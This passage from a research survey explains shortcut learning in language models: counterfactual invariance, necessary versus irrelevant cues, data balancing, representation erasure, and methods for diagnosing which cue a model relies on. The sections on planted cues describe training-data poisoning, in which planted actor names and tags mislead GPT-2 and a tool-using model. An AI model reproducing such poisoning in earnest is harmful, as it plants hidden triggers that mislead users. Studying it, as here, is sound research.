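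Balancing the pairs as well would remove this cue, but it would also leave the model nothing to learn, because each pair would have to appear equally often with both labels. "Not good" would then be positive half the time. Schwartz and Stanovsky point out that a dataset balanced for every combination of words up to the length of its longest text contains no information about the labels. They leave open whether some intermediate degree of balancing would remove all the spurious cues and keep enough of the useful ones.

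Combinations of words predict answers in some newer benchmarks. In *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers on features such as the single words and adjacent word pairs in the prompts of nineteen multiple-choice benchmarks. The classifiers did well on several benchmarks and no better than chance on others. Language models often, but not consistently, scored higher on the questions that the classifiers answered correctly. Pacchiardi and colleagues say their evidence is inconclusive about whether the models use these cues.

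### Pizza, sushi and cause

Gardner and colleagues' criterion treats "pizza" and "amazing" alike if both predict a positive review. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that changing the two words has different effects. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" leaves the opinion positive, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative.

Eisenstein shows the difference with artificial reviews that each name a food and express an opinion. A number α between −1 and 1 controls how strongly the food and the opinion are linked.

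| Review | Probability | With α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza, positive | (1 + α) / 4 | 0.40 |
| Pizza, negative | (1 − α) / 4 | 0.10 |
| Sushi, positive | (1 − α) / 4 | 0.10 |
| Sushi, negative | (1 + α) / 4 | 0.40 |

With α = 0.6, half of the reviews are about pizza, and 0.40 / 0.50 = 80% of those are positive. "Pizza" is therefore a good predictor, but swapping the food never changes the label, because the label depends only on the rest of the sentence.

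The requirement that a model should ignore such a swap has a formal name, counterfactual invariance. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define it for a predictor f and some property Z that should not matter. If X(z) is the text that would have existed had Z been z, with all else fixed, then

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

A classifier that meets this condition gives the same answer to "the pizza was amazing" and "the sushi was amazing".

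Veitch and colleagues describe two ways an irrelevant property can become linked to a label. One is a common cause. For example, people who review books may be more cheerful than people who review clothes, and also more generous with votes for helpful reviews. The other is selection. A dataset might include only films with at least 100 reviews, and if only excellent horror films attract that many, horror will seem to predict high ratings. Either link can change when the data come from somewhere else. Eisenstein makes the same point about α. Its sign could easily differ in a city that prefers sushi, while the word "amazing" is unlikely to become negative.

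Checking invariance directly requires pairs of texts that differ only in Z, and these rarely exist. Veitch and colleagues therefore work out what an invariant model's predictions should look like in ordinary data, which depends on how the data arose. If the label influences the text, as when a reviewer chooses a rating and then explains it, the predictions should be unrelated to Z among texts with the same true label. If the text influences the label, and a common cause is the only source of the link between Z and the label, the predictions should be unrelated to Z overall.

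The choice matters for the pizza reviews. A perfect classifier would call 80% of the pizza reviews and 20% of the sushi reviews positive, so training it to remove this difference would force it to make mistakes. Comparing only positive pizza reviews with positive sushi reviews would show no difference, so training on that comparison would not force mistakes. Bias@C, the measure used in the experiments on food and shoe size, also compares texts with the same true label, which suits reviews whose ratings came first.

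### Negation that predicts nothing

Conversely, a word can affect the label without predicting it. Eisenstein extends the model with plain verbs such as "was", negated verbs such as "wasn't", and positive and negative adjectives. Suppose half of the positive reviews say the food "was delicious" and half that it "wasn't disappointing", while half of the negative reviews say it "was disappointing" and half that it "wasn't delicious". Each of these words then occurs equally often in positive and negative reviews, so Gardner and colleagues' test would flag none of them. But changing either the verb or the adjective in any review reverses its meaning.

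Real writing is far less balanced. Suppose 90% of both positive and negative reviews use a plain verb, and the two labels are equally common. Negation then doesn't predict the label, but 90% of the reviews with a positive adjective are positive. Making "delicious" uninformative as well would require people to use negation in half their sentences. Eisenstein concludes that almost every word in a natural dataset will predict something, so identifying the cues that threaten a model's reliability requires knowledge of the task as well as correlations.

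Counterfactual invariance distinguishes "pizza" from the other words, but it does not distinguish "not" from "amazing", because changing either one can change the label. Many researchers would like to treat these two words differently, because "amazing" expresses an opinion and "not" only reverses one. Eisenstein suggests, without developing the idea, that this might be justified by considering many tasks at once and preferring models in which each word directly affects only a few labels.

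### Necessary and sufficient cues

Joshi and colleagues, whose objection to the HANS test came up earlier, separate the two words by asking two questions about each cue. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that the label would change if the cue were replaced:

PN = P(label stops being y if the cue is replaced | cue present, label y).

The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding the cue would produce the label:

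PS = P(label becomes y if the cue is added | cue absent, label not y).

Both are averages over many texts, because the effect of a word depends on its context. For example, removing "not" usually stops a hypothesis from contradicting its premise. But if the premise is "The woman was happy" and in the hypothesis she angrily remarks "This will not work!", removing "not" leaves the contradiction in place, because it comes from "angrily".

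"Spielberg" has a low PN and a low PS. Replacing it with another director's name in "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" leaves the review positive, and adding it to a hostile review does not make the review favourable. Joshi and colleagues call such features irrelevant. "Not" has a high PN for contradiction but a low PS, because adding it to an arbitrary hypothesis will often produce a label other than contradiction. Joshi and colleagues call features like this necessary, and a model should use them, but only together with the rest of the text.

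They define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS, so both "Spielberg" and "not" count as spurious. They admit that this definition is strict, since context can alter the effect of almost any word, and suggest treating a feature as legitimate in practice if its PS is high. For example, adding the sentence "the movie is brilliant" to a neutral review will usually make it positive. The word "amazing" is probably legitimate by this standard too, though its PN would vary with the length of the review. Removing it may change the label of a one-line review, but it would not change the label of a long one in which many other words express the same opinion.

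Word overlap in NLI is harder to judge because one cannot delete it like a single word. Joshi and colleagues start from the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" and replace parts of an entailed hypothesis.

| Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|
| The actor paid the doctor. (original) | Entailment |
| The teacher paid the doctor. | Neutral |
| The actor liked the doctor. | Neutral |
| The actor paid the guard. | Neutral |
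| An actor paid the doctor. | Entailment |

Three of the four replacements change the label, and few random replacements are as harmless as replacing "the" with "an", so overlap has a high probability of necessity (PN). Its probability of sufficiency (PS) is low, because a sentence can be changed to use only the premise's words without being entailed by the premise. For example, "The actor paid the guard" could become "The actor paid the doctor", which the premise entails, or "The doctor paid the actor", which it does not.

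Joshi and colleagues also roughly estimated PN by having a language model fill in replacements for 20 examples and labelling the results themselves. PN was 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for overlap and 0 for a punctuation mark they had planted.

### Replacing a word or replacing its meaning

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava disagree that overlap and negation are necessary, describing both as logically independent of the relation between the two sentences. Much of the disagreement arises because the two groups consider different kinds of edit. Joshi and colleagues replace a word with any other that fits, which usually changes what the sentence says. Ravuru and Srivastava rewrite the pair to remove the surface pattern while preserving the relation between the sentences. Of the 100 rewrites they checked, 94 kept the correct label.

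Both groups can be right, because a task can require a meaning without requiring the particular words that express it. A reader has to know that "The plan did not succeed" describes a failure, but "The plan failed" means the same thing without the word "not". Similarly, an entailed hypothesis must agree with its premise, but it need not repeat the premise's words. A sound model would respond to a change in meaning and ignore a change in wording that keeps the meaning the same, so a fair test of a necessary cue has to specify which of the two it changes.

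The same method gives a different result for words like "amazing". In each of two sets of film reviews, Ravuru and Srivastava found ten verbal cues strongly linked to the label, with average odds ratios of about 5. Thirteen of the twenty occurred often enough for a further test on BERT. Removing these cues from reviews while keeping the opinion had no significant effect on BERT's predictions for any of the thirteen. BERT evidently did not depend on those words when other words expressed the same opinion. They tested only one model, trained once, so this is only modest evidence, but it fits the view that such words are legitimate cues even though a correlation test flags them.

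### Balancing the data and erasing the cue

The distinction between irrelevant and necessary cues matters in practice. One common remedy balances the training data so that the cue no longer predicts the label. Another erases the cue from the model's internal representation of the text. Joshi and colleagues tested both with RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model, on MultiNLI.

They added "!!" to the end of some hypotheses as an irrelevant cue and compared it with word overlap. For overlap, they used pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also occurred in the premise and pairs in which less than 20% did. They balanced the labels within each group, trained a model on only one group and tested it on the other. If balancing the labels had stopped the model from relying on the cue, it would have done equally well on both groups.

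That is roughly what happened with "!!". But models trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially the entailed ones, even though overlap did not predict the label in their training data. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the two groups require different knowledge. For a high-overlap pair, a model may only need to know that "the whole week" means "the entire week", while a low-overlap pair may require knowing that northern Canada is cold.

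This experiment shows that equal accuracy with and without the cue is the wrong goal when examples with the cue pose a different kind of problem from examples without it. It does not show that balancing is useless for necessary cues, since in practice a balanced training set would contain both groups. Joshi and colleagues say balancing generally helps, because it gives the model more practice with rare combinations such as double negatives.

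The erasure method repeatedly trains a simple classifier to detect the cue in the model's representation, then removes the information the classifier relied on. Erasing "!!" had little effect on the model's performance on the task. Largely erasing overlap took about 300 rounds, and by then accuracy had fallen sharply on the items that the overlap rule gets wrong. Erasure had apparently removed information the model needed to compare the sentences. The effect of erasing negation was between the two, with accuracy holding up for longer before it suddenly dropped.

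If a model learns to understand "not good" as a unit, a classifier can still tell that the unit contains "not". This may explain why Mendelson and Belinkov found that debiasing often makes a cue easier to detect inside a model. Joshi and colleagues scored how easily a simple classifier could extract each cue, with higher scores meaning easier extraction. Balancing the data left the score for overlap almost unchanged (3.5 to 3.6) but cut the score for "!!" from 47.6 to 10.2. Two other debiasing methods barely changed the score for "!!" (42.9 and 48.5), so debiasing does not always make even an irrelevant cue harder to extract.

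*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) is more recent but also used older models. Erasing overlap, negation and similar cues from BERT lowered its accuracy by about 15 points on MultiNLI and from 80.1% to 62.6% on SNLI. RoBERTa lost only 2 points on SNLI, so the harm from erasing a necessary cue depends on the model.

They also tested both remedies on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, in which mentions of groups such as Muslims or gay people are linked to toxicity. They measured accuracy on the worst of 16 subsets, one for each combination of eight identities and two labels. Erasing the cues raised BERT's accuracy from 59.0% to 65.4%, and retraining its last layer on balanced data raised it to 71.8%. The same retraining did not help BERT on NLI. These results broadly match the earlier ones if mentioning a group is irrelevant to whether a comment is toxic.

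But such a mention can be relevant, because some comments are toxic only because of the group they attack. Ignoring this can make a model worse at classifying toxic comments. Ravuru and Srivastava applied one of the other debiasing methods first with the cues they had discovered, which included most of the identity terms, and separately with a list of insults. With the discovered cues, the model did better on harmless comments about all eight groups but worse on toxic comments about all eight than it did with the list of insults.

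### How the purpose changes the answer

CivilComments also raises the question of why a correlation counts as a fault. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined 287 research papers and found that only 12 defined spurious correlations in terms of causation. The others objected to such correlations on one or more of four grounds.

| Ground for rejecting a correlation | Papers | Share |
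|---|---|---|
| It does not hold in new data | 126 | 44% |
| It is not relevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
| It is socially or ethically harmful | 80 | 28% |
| A person doing the task would not use it | 53 | 18% |

These grounds can conflict. Bell and Wang note that online abuse targets minority groups more than others, so the link between mentioning a group and toxicity is stable and would hold in new data. But a model that relies on this link will flag innocent comments by or about those groups, which is a reason to reject the cue as harmful. Conversely, a medical system may be valuable because it uses signs that no doctor would notice.

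The usual definition of a shortcut, a rule that fails under more demanding test conditions, rests on the first of these grounds. This definition is incomplete unless it specifies the conditions, because no rule works on every possible dataset. A model that relies on the word "pizza" will do well as long as the restaurant reviews come from a city where people love pizza. Defining a shortcut by what a competent reader would use rests on the last ground, and readers differ in what they use.

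Whether a word is a shortcut or legitimate evidence can depend on the task. "Pizza" doesn't indicate whether a review is favourable, but it is the right cue for identifying what the review is about. "Spielberg" is irrelevant to what a particular critic thought of a film, though it would be reasonable evidence for predicting, before any reviews appear, how critics will receive it. Veitch and colleagues make the same point about a film's genre, and leave the analyst to judge whether using it is reasonable in a given application.

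Schwartz and Stanovsky go further and argue that models need many correlations that sometimes fail. People are usually happy to receive a gift, so a reader who knows only that someone received one can reasonably assume that person was pleased. Balancing the data until gifts no longer predicted happiness would remove this knowledge. On their view, a model errs when it keeps the assumption even though the text says the gift was unwelcome. They also recommend that models sometimes decline to answer or ask for more information instead of assuming the usual case.

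### Placing the five types

For most cues in the earlier experiments, we can ask whether the correct answer would change if only the cue changed. The table applies this question to typical examples of each type of cue, using Joshi and colleagues' two categories.

| Type | Typical rule | Would changing the cue change the correct answer? | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicon | "honestly" or "Spielberg" → high rating | No | Irrelevant |
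| Lexicon | "not" → contradiction | Often | Necessary, not sufficient |
| Overlap | shared words → entailment | Often, unless the new words mean the same | Necessary, not sufficient |
| Position | first sentence → answer | Rarely | Irrelevant |
| Style | formal English → high rating | No, if the opinion survives the rewriting | Irrelevant |
| Concept | food → high rating | No | Irrelevant |

Gardner and colleagues' test applies most naturally to lexicon shortcuts, because it examines one word at a time. It would miss overlap completely, since whether a word is shared depends on the other text, and would miss an answer's position for a similar reason. It could detect a style or a concept only through individual words, such as "hark" for Shakespeare's style or "burger" for food. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a simple feature is somewhat arbitrary, and one could apply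 the same formula to overlap or sentence position by counting those directly.

Position is the clearest case of an irrelevant cue, but it sometimes matters. Moving a sentence that begins "The following year" can change which year it refers to, and reordering the other answer options can make "both A and B" incorrect.

Du and colleagues describe style as a pattern independent of meaning, which makes it irrelevant by definition. In practice, rewriting a text doesn't fully separate style from meaning, as the emotion texts in Shakespeare's style showed. Style can also be part of what a grader has to judge.

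Concept cues vary the most in whether they are legitimate evidence. Veitch and colleagues expect a classifier to treat "tasty Mexican food" and "tasty Indian food" alike, and a mention of food or shoe size is similarly neutral. A favourable opinion about a beer's aroma does not make the palate better, so it is irrelevant by the causal criteria, but it is still evidence because a well-made beer is likely to have both a good aroma and a good palate. A reader who knew only that the reviewer loved the smell could reasonably guess a high palate rating, and should drop that guess on reading that the beer tasted flat.

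## Working out which shortcut a model is using

If a model relies on a shortcut, its errors should favour the answer that the cue predicts. A drop in accuracy alone is not enough to identify the shortcut, because unfamiliar or confusing text can also cause errors.

Suppose two models each classify 300 NLI pairs, 100 for each label. Both get 80 of the 100 pairs right for each label and split their errors evenly between the two wrong labels. An experimenter then adds a clause to each hypothesis that contains "not" but leaves the meaning unchanged. The table gives invented counts of how often each model now answers "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction", in that order.

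| Correct label | Distracted model | Model with a negation rule |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 60, 20, 20 | 45, 10, 45 |
| Neutral | 20, 60, 20 | 10, 45, 45 |
| Contradiction | 20, 20, 60 | 5, 5, 90 |
| All pairs | 100, 100, 100 | 60, 60, 180 |

Accuracy falls from 80% to 60% for both models. The distracted model makes more errors of every kind. The model with a negation rule answers "contradiction" 180 times instead of 100, and it correctly identifies 90 of the true contradictions, up from 80. The same reasoning applies to splitting the HANS results by correct label.

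A model may also lean towards one answer because it is confused and falls back on a default answer. Two controls help to rule this out. If the cue is the cause, a similar edit without it should remove the lean, and inserting a cue for the opposite answer should reverse the lean.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used both controls. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on film reviews in which one actor's name appeared in positive reviews and another's in negative ones. Only 0.3% of the training reviews contained these names. They then swapped the names in test reviews. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

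| Review | Name linked to positive | Original name | Name linked to negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8 | 84.1 | 54.3 |
| Negative | 33.4 | 69.9 | 87.4 |

Each planted name raised accuracy on one kind of review and lowered it on the other, a pattern that general confusion would not produce. In a separate check with random names, the model's accuracy was 83.1% on positive reviews and 72.2% on negative ones, so swapping a name did little harm by itself. When 1% of the training reviews contained a planted name, the model misclassified every test review in which the name was associated with the wrong label.

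Two cues can be equally strong in the training data without a model learning both. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports a test of this on a language model that can call a search engine or run Python code. In one experiment, a tag suggestive of searching appeared in factual training questions. Adding the tag to maths problems, where searching is unnecessary, raised the study's measure of search calls by 39.2 on one set of problems and 19.9 on another. In the reverse experiment, tags suggestive of code were an equally strong cue in maths training problems. Adding them to factual questions raised the measure of needless Python calls by at most 3.8. The model's accuracy had improved during training on factual questions but hardly at all on maths, so it may have learned little from the maths examples.

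### Questions that only one shortcut can solve

When several cues point to the same answer throughout the training data, training scores cannot show which one a model uses. In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) therefore trained models on questions that any of several shortcuts could solve, then tested them on questions that only one could solve.

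For extractive question answering, they studied three shortcuts:

- Position: take the answer from the first sentence.
- Word matching: take it from the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question.
- Type matching: choose the only name, date or other item of the type that the question asks for.

Suppose the question is "Who designed the Harbour Bridge?" and the passage reads "Ada Cole drew up the plans for the crossing. Tom Reed, who designed the Harbour Bridge lighting, joined her later." The answer, Ada Cole, is in the first sentence, so the position shortcut works. Word matching leads to Tom Reed, and type matching fails because the passage names two people. If a model does well on many questions like this one but badly on questions that only word matching can solve, it probably relies on position more than on word matching.

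Shinoda and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa on SQuAD and Natural Questions. Throughout training, both models scored highest on questions where only the position shortcut worked. They also did better on questions where only word matching or only type matching worked than on questions where no shortcut did, and the researchers infer that the models had learned a mixture of shortcuts. Part of that difference may be because the questions vary in difficulty, though, since a passage that names only one person is also easier for a careful reader.

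For multiple-choice questions, they compared a lexicon shortcut with an overlap shortcut. The lexicon shortcut was to choose an option containing the word most strongly linked to correct options. That word was "and" in RACE, a set of English exam questions, and "a" in ReClor, a set of logical reasoning questions. The overlap shortcut was to choose the option with the largest share of words that also appeared in the passage and question.

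Early in training, the models did better on questions where only word overlap pointed to the right answer, but by the end they did better on questions where only the word "and" pointed to it. This reversal occurred only in the multiple-choice tasks. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that the models could already compare texts for shared words but needed hundreds of training steps to learn that "and" predicts the answer in one dataset.

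They also measured how easy each shortcut was to learn. They trained a model on a small portion of the questions that only one shortcut could solve, tested it on the next portion, added that portion to the training data and repeated the process. The total cost in bits is

L = Σ −log₂ p(correct answer to question n),

where each probability comes from a model trained only on earlier portions. A model that learns quickly soon gives the correct answers high probabilities, so its total is low. The table gives the totals in thousands of bits. They depend on the size of each dataset, so only figures for the same dataset are comparable.

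| Dataset | Shortcut | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Position | 4.65 | 4.22 |
| SQuAD | Word matching | 4.94 | 3.73 |
| SQuAD | Type matching | 5.75 | 4.52 |
| Natural Questions | Position | 6.28 | 5.37 |
| Natural Questions | Word matching | 12.24 | 9.08 |
| Natural Questions | Type matching | 11.76 | 8.83 |
| RACE | Single word | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| RACE | Overlap | 4.16 | 3.55 |
| ReClor | Single word | 0.33 | 0.28 |
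| ReClor | Overlap | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Guessing among four options takes 2 bits per question, or 6,000 bits for the 3,000 RACE questions. BERT needed only 520 bits with the word cue and 4,160 with overlap. Guessing on ReClor's 300 questions would take 600 bits, and by that measure BERT learned very little from overlap there. The main exception to the preferred order is that RoBERTa learned word matching more easily than position on SQuAD.

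The easier shortcuts also took fewer counterexamples to overcome. When the position shortcut failed for 70% of the training questions, BERT did equally well on questions where the shortcut worked and questions where it didn't. The figure was 80% for the single-word shortcut and 90% for overlap in multiple-choice questions. For word matching and type matching, a gap remained at almost every proportion. About a third of the answers in ordinary SQuAD are in the first sentence, so the position shortcut already fails for close to 70% of its questions. This fits Ko and colleagues' finding that BERT trained on all of SQuAD did equally well on first-sentence answers and the rest.

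No one seems to have published a repeat of these comparisons on models from 2025 or 2026.

### Several cues in one input

Sun and colleagues first posted their study of combined cues in May 2025 and later added newer models. They began by finding which label each cue favours, testing GPT-5.1 as they did for the overlap results described earlier. The table shows the percentage of answers in which the model chose each label, when each label was correct a third of the time.

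| Cue | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis over five words shorter than premise | 39.4 | 25.2 | 35.4 |
| Speculative word, such as "might" | 39.5 | 25.8 | 34.7 |
| Sentences with very similar meanings | 40.7 | 24.0 | 35.2 |
| Sentences with less similar meanings | 24.7 | 44.0 | 31.3 |
| Man in a typically male occupation | 58.9 | 6.3 | 34.8 |
| Man in a typically female occupation | 36.0 | 6.3 | 57.7 |

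The evidence is stronger for similarity and occupation than for the other cues, because the favoured label changes when the cue is reversed. There is no such comparison for short hypotheses or speculative words, so GPT-5.1 may choose "neutral" too rarely on MultiNLI whether or not those cues are present.

The items described earlier combine high overlap with four other cues for "entailment". They also contain a speculative word and sentences with similar meanings. Sun and colleagues compared them with a second set, in which each item had three of the five cues, chosen at random. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first without and then with extended reasoning. Guessing would score 33%.

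| Model | Three cues | Five cues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 68.6 → 71.4 | 53.2 → 53.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.5 → 81.7 | 54.7 → 56.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.7 → 87.9 | 55.8 → 57.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.9 → 82.3 | 61.1 → 63.4 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the cues reinforce one another, but the greater frequency of the occupation cue could explain much of the fall from three cues to five. This cue had by far the strongest effect on GPT-5.1, and every five-cue item includes it, while a random choice of three cues out of five includes it about 60% of the time.

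As expected, all four models made more errors on neutral and contradictory items than on entailed ones. The neutral items depend on a gender that the premise leaves unstated, but the contradictory ones call the person "he" in both sentences, so assumptions about gender cannot explain the errors on those. The contradictory items may still be harder for other reasons. Testing the models on the same items with one cue removed at a time would show how much each cue contributes.

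Two cues in the same example can also favour different labels. Sun and colleagues selected SNLI sentence pairs with similar meanings, which favour "entailment", and low word overlap, which favours "neutral". Gemma 3 27B scored 74.3% on pairs with both cues, 73.6% on pairs with only similar meanings and 71.5% on pairs with only low overlap. Sun and colleagues interpret this as the cues partly cancelling out, but with 6,000 pairs in each set, the 0.7-point difference between the first two scores could easily be chance.

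### Testing on other question-answering datasets

Researchers often test a model on datasets from other sources and treat a high score as a sign that it does not rely on shortcuts. In August 2025, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues examined this assumption in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, using ten question-answering models trained on SQuAD.

They ranked the models by accuracy on five other datasets, then separately by reliance on five shortcuts: choosing an answer close to words from the question, the first item of the right type, an answer that repeats words from the question, or an answer of a certain length, and matching rare words. To measure reliance on each shortcut, they split SQuAD's test questions into those the shortcut could solve and those it could not, then calculated the relative drop in accuracy from the first group to the second.

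They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

The rank correlation τ is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if one reverses the other. The table gives τ between the ranking by accuracy on each dataset and the ranking by average reliance on shortcuts, lowest first. The last column comes from a separate experiment, which trained RoBERTa-large on each dataset and measured its average drop on the SQuAD questions that a shortcut could not solve.

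| Dataset | τ when used for testing | Drop when used for training |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

Ten models form 45 pairs, so a τ of 0.81 means about four pairs are in the wrong order, while 0.09 means about 20 are. Natural Questions and SearchQA were therefore worse indicators of shortcut reliance than SQuAD's own test questions. One reason may be that the other datasets contain the same shortcuts, as the results from training on them suggest. If so, a model that relies on a shortcut can score well on them too.

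T5-large scored best on both NewsQA and Natural Questions, and its average drop was 4.7%. A version of ELECTRA-large had the lowest average drop, at 3.6%. The two rankings disagree, but the practical difference between these models is small.

Even TriviaQA revealed some shortcuts much better than others. Its τ was 0.78 for closeness to question words but only 0.29 for answer length, which caused the largest drop in all ten models. That drop may not be entirely due to a shortcut, because Štefánik and colleagues counted only exact matches as correct, and longer answers give a model more chances to get a word wrong.

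### Scoring the contribution of each word

Feature attribution gives each word of an input a score for its contribution to a prediction. SHAP, one such method, estimates how much a word changes the model's score for a label when added to different combinations of the other words, then averages these changes. Suppose a model's score for the top rating is 0 with neither of two words, 1 with "honestly" alone, 2 with "great" alone and 4 with both. "Honestly" adds 1 by itself and 2 when "great" is already present, so its SHAP value is 1.5. The value for "great" is 2.5, and the two values add up to 4, the score with both words.

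Zhou and colleagues planted the word "honestly" in Yelp reviews and calculated SHAP values for BERT on 100 test reviews. After training at full cue strength, "honestly" contributed an average of 1.58 towards the highest rating and −0.85 towards the lowest. At a strength of 0.8, these values shrank to 0.53 and −0.23. The accuracy gap between the ordinary and reversed tests shrank by a similar proportion, so the two measures agree.

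Other words had average values close to zero, but BERT may still have used them, since words of praise and complaint would largely cancel out in an average. When 15 phrases replaced "honestly", their average contribution towards the highest rating was 0.33 at full strength. Each phrase was rarer in training, and longer phrases may also have spread their contribution over several words.

Attribution methods can disagree about the same prediction. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) give the example of a film review in which one method ranked "Eastwood" as the most important word and two others ranked it as the least important. To find out which methods to trust, they planted artificial words that determined the label. Models trained with these words scored almost 100% on test texts labelled by the same rule, while models trained without them scored 50%.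 They could therefore be confident that the first group of models used the planted words, and they checked how often each method ranked those words at the top.

The planted cues were a single word, a word that counted only when another was present, and a pair of words whose order determined the label. The table gives the share of planted words that each method found, averaged over these cues and three datasets. The LSTM is an older type of network that reads words in sequence.

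| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient size: how sensitive the prediction is to small changes in a word's representation | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Gradient times input: the same gradient combined with the representation itself | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| LIME: a simple model fitted to predictions on texts with words masked | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The best method for BERT was the worst for the LSTM, so a method that works on one model may fail on another. Bastings and colleagues did not test SHAP, and they limited their study to words because highlighting words is a poor way to reveal overlap or a grammatical pattern. A reader who saw a dozen highlighted words would not know that the cue was their presence in both texts.

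Researchers can also look for the parts of a model that process a cue. Eshuijs and colleagues studied GPT-2's attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. They found that a few heads in the later layers focused on the planted actors' names and pushed the prediction towards a label. With these heads switched off, misleading names lowered accuracy by an average of 6 points instead of 30, so the heads contributed to the errors. An attribution method based on such heads separated planted names from random ones about as well as LIME, and needed one run of the model instead of 3,000.

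A high score for a word shows that the word affected the prediction, but deciding whether it is a shortcut requires a further criterion, such as necessity or sufficiency.

### Changing only the suspected cue

A counterfactual edit changes the cue and keeps the rest of the input the same, so it tests the cue more directly. It can also test cues that aren't tied to a single word. In October 2026, Matton and colleagues used such edits to measure a shortcut and reduce its effect, studying gender in biographies and users' opinions about maths solutions.

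Their measure uses log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of one label divided by the probability of the other. If the cue is unrelated to the rest of the text among examples with the same label, and the model has learned the training data perfectly, then for a text edited to have cue value s,

log-odds from the model = log-odds from the content alone + λ(s),

λ(s) = log [P(s | label 1) / P(s | label 0)],

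with both probabilities taken from the training data. The content is the same in every edit, so the difference between two edits depends only on the cue. Averaging this difference over many texts gives the strength of the shortcut without any labels.

Suppose half of the training biographies are of paralegals and half are of attorneys, and 95% of the paralegals and 5% of the attorneys are women. Then λ is log 19, or 2.94, for women and −2.94 for men. If the rest of a biography implies an 80% chance that the person is a paralegal, the model will give a probability of 98.7% for paralegal when the biography describes a woman and 17.4% when it describes a man.

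Matton and colleagues average the predictions over the edits to reduce the effect of the shortcut. A plain average here is 58%, below the correct 80%, but they prove that, under their assumptions, averaging with any fixed weights ranks texts in the same order as the content alone would. Getting 80% requires weights of 0.77 for the woman's version and 0.23 for the man's, which are the shares of women and men among training biographies with this content.

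Matton and colleagues prove that the best weights are always such training shares. They say this means the weights generally cannot be worked out from the trained model and unlabelled test data, though they do not prove this separately. In the example, a model would also give 98.7% and 17.4% if women made up half of the training attorneys and 99.7% of the paralegals, but the content would then imply a 97% chance of a paralegal, not 80%. We cannot tell from the two predictions alone which of these figures is correct.

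One way around this is to estimate the weights from the probability the model assigns to each edited text. This works if the model's probabilities match the training data and the edits are equally natural. Matton and colleagues use these weights only if the cue has a strong effect and the weights vary with the content as expected, without favouring the same version in nearly every case. Otherwise, they use a plain average.

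On test data with the cue reversed, this averaging method raised mean AUROC from 0.062 to 0.725 for maths solutions and from 0.271 to 0.930 for biographies. These models had learned to predict both the whole text and the label. Similar models trained on balanced data scored 0.688 and 0.938. When the cue still predicted the label as it had in training, the method lowered AUROC from 0.961 to 0.725 for maths and from 0.988 to 0.921 for biographies, because it removed a cue that was still useful.

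The method requires knowing the cue in advance and being able to edit it cleanly. For the maths problems, the edit replaced one sentence. For the biographies, Claude Opus changed names, pronouns and other signs of gender, Claude Sonnet checked the results, and a program rejected edits that changed the length too much. Other kinds of cue are harder to isolate, and the table gives a suitable edit for each type.

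| Type | Edit that isolates the cue | What else the edit may change |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicon | Replace the word with a similar one that has no link to a label, such as another actor's name. | Fluency and length. Replacing a word such as "not" may also change the correct answer. |
| Overlap | Replace shared words with synonyms, keeping the relation between the texts. | Shades of meaning and how familiar the words are. |
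| Position | Move the sentence that contains the answer, or reorder the options. | The flow of the passage, and the meaning of phrases that refer to other sentences or options. |
| Style | Rewrite the text in two styles and compare the versions. | Length, detail and strength of opinion. A length limit may cut long texts short, while a generous one may add irrelevant text to short ones. |
| Concept | Replace the subject but keep the opinion, using names absent from training, as in the test with new countries and cities. | Plausibility and the meaning of opinion words. "Greasy" may be a complaint about pizza but makes little sense for a film. |

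## Which types appear in which tasks

Song and colleagues considered whether each of ten kinds of shortcut occurs in each of six kinds of task. The table shows their judgments for the five main types and for group dynamics, which is the influence of the other options or demonstrations. "Studied" means they cite at least one study. "Likely" means they think the shortcut may occur but found no research that examined it in depth. In information extraction, a model pulls facts from a text, such as names and the relations between them. In a cloze task, it fills in a missing word.

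| Type | Text classification | Information extraction | NLI | Cloze | Question answering | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicon | studied | studied | studied | likely | studied | studied |
| Overlap | no | no | studied | no | studied | in some cases |
| Position | likely | likely | studied | likely | studied | studied |
| Style | studied | likely | studied | likely | likely | likely |
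| Concept | studied | likely | likely | likely | likely | likely |
| Group dynamics | studied | studied | studied | likely | studied | likely |

The other four rows of their table cover preferences that a model already has. For example, they cite studies of a preference for certain label names in all six tasks, but treat skipping steps as a problem only in reasoning tasks.

### What the form of a task allows

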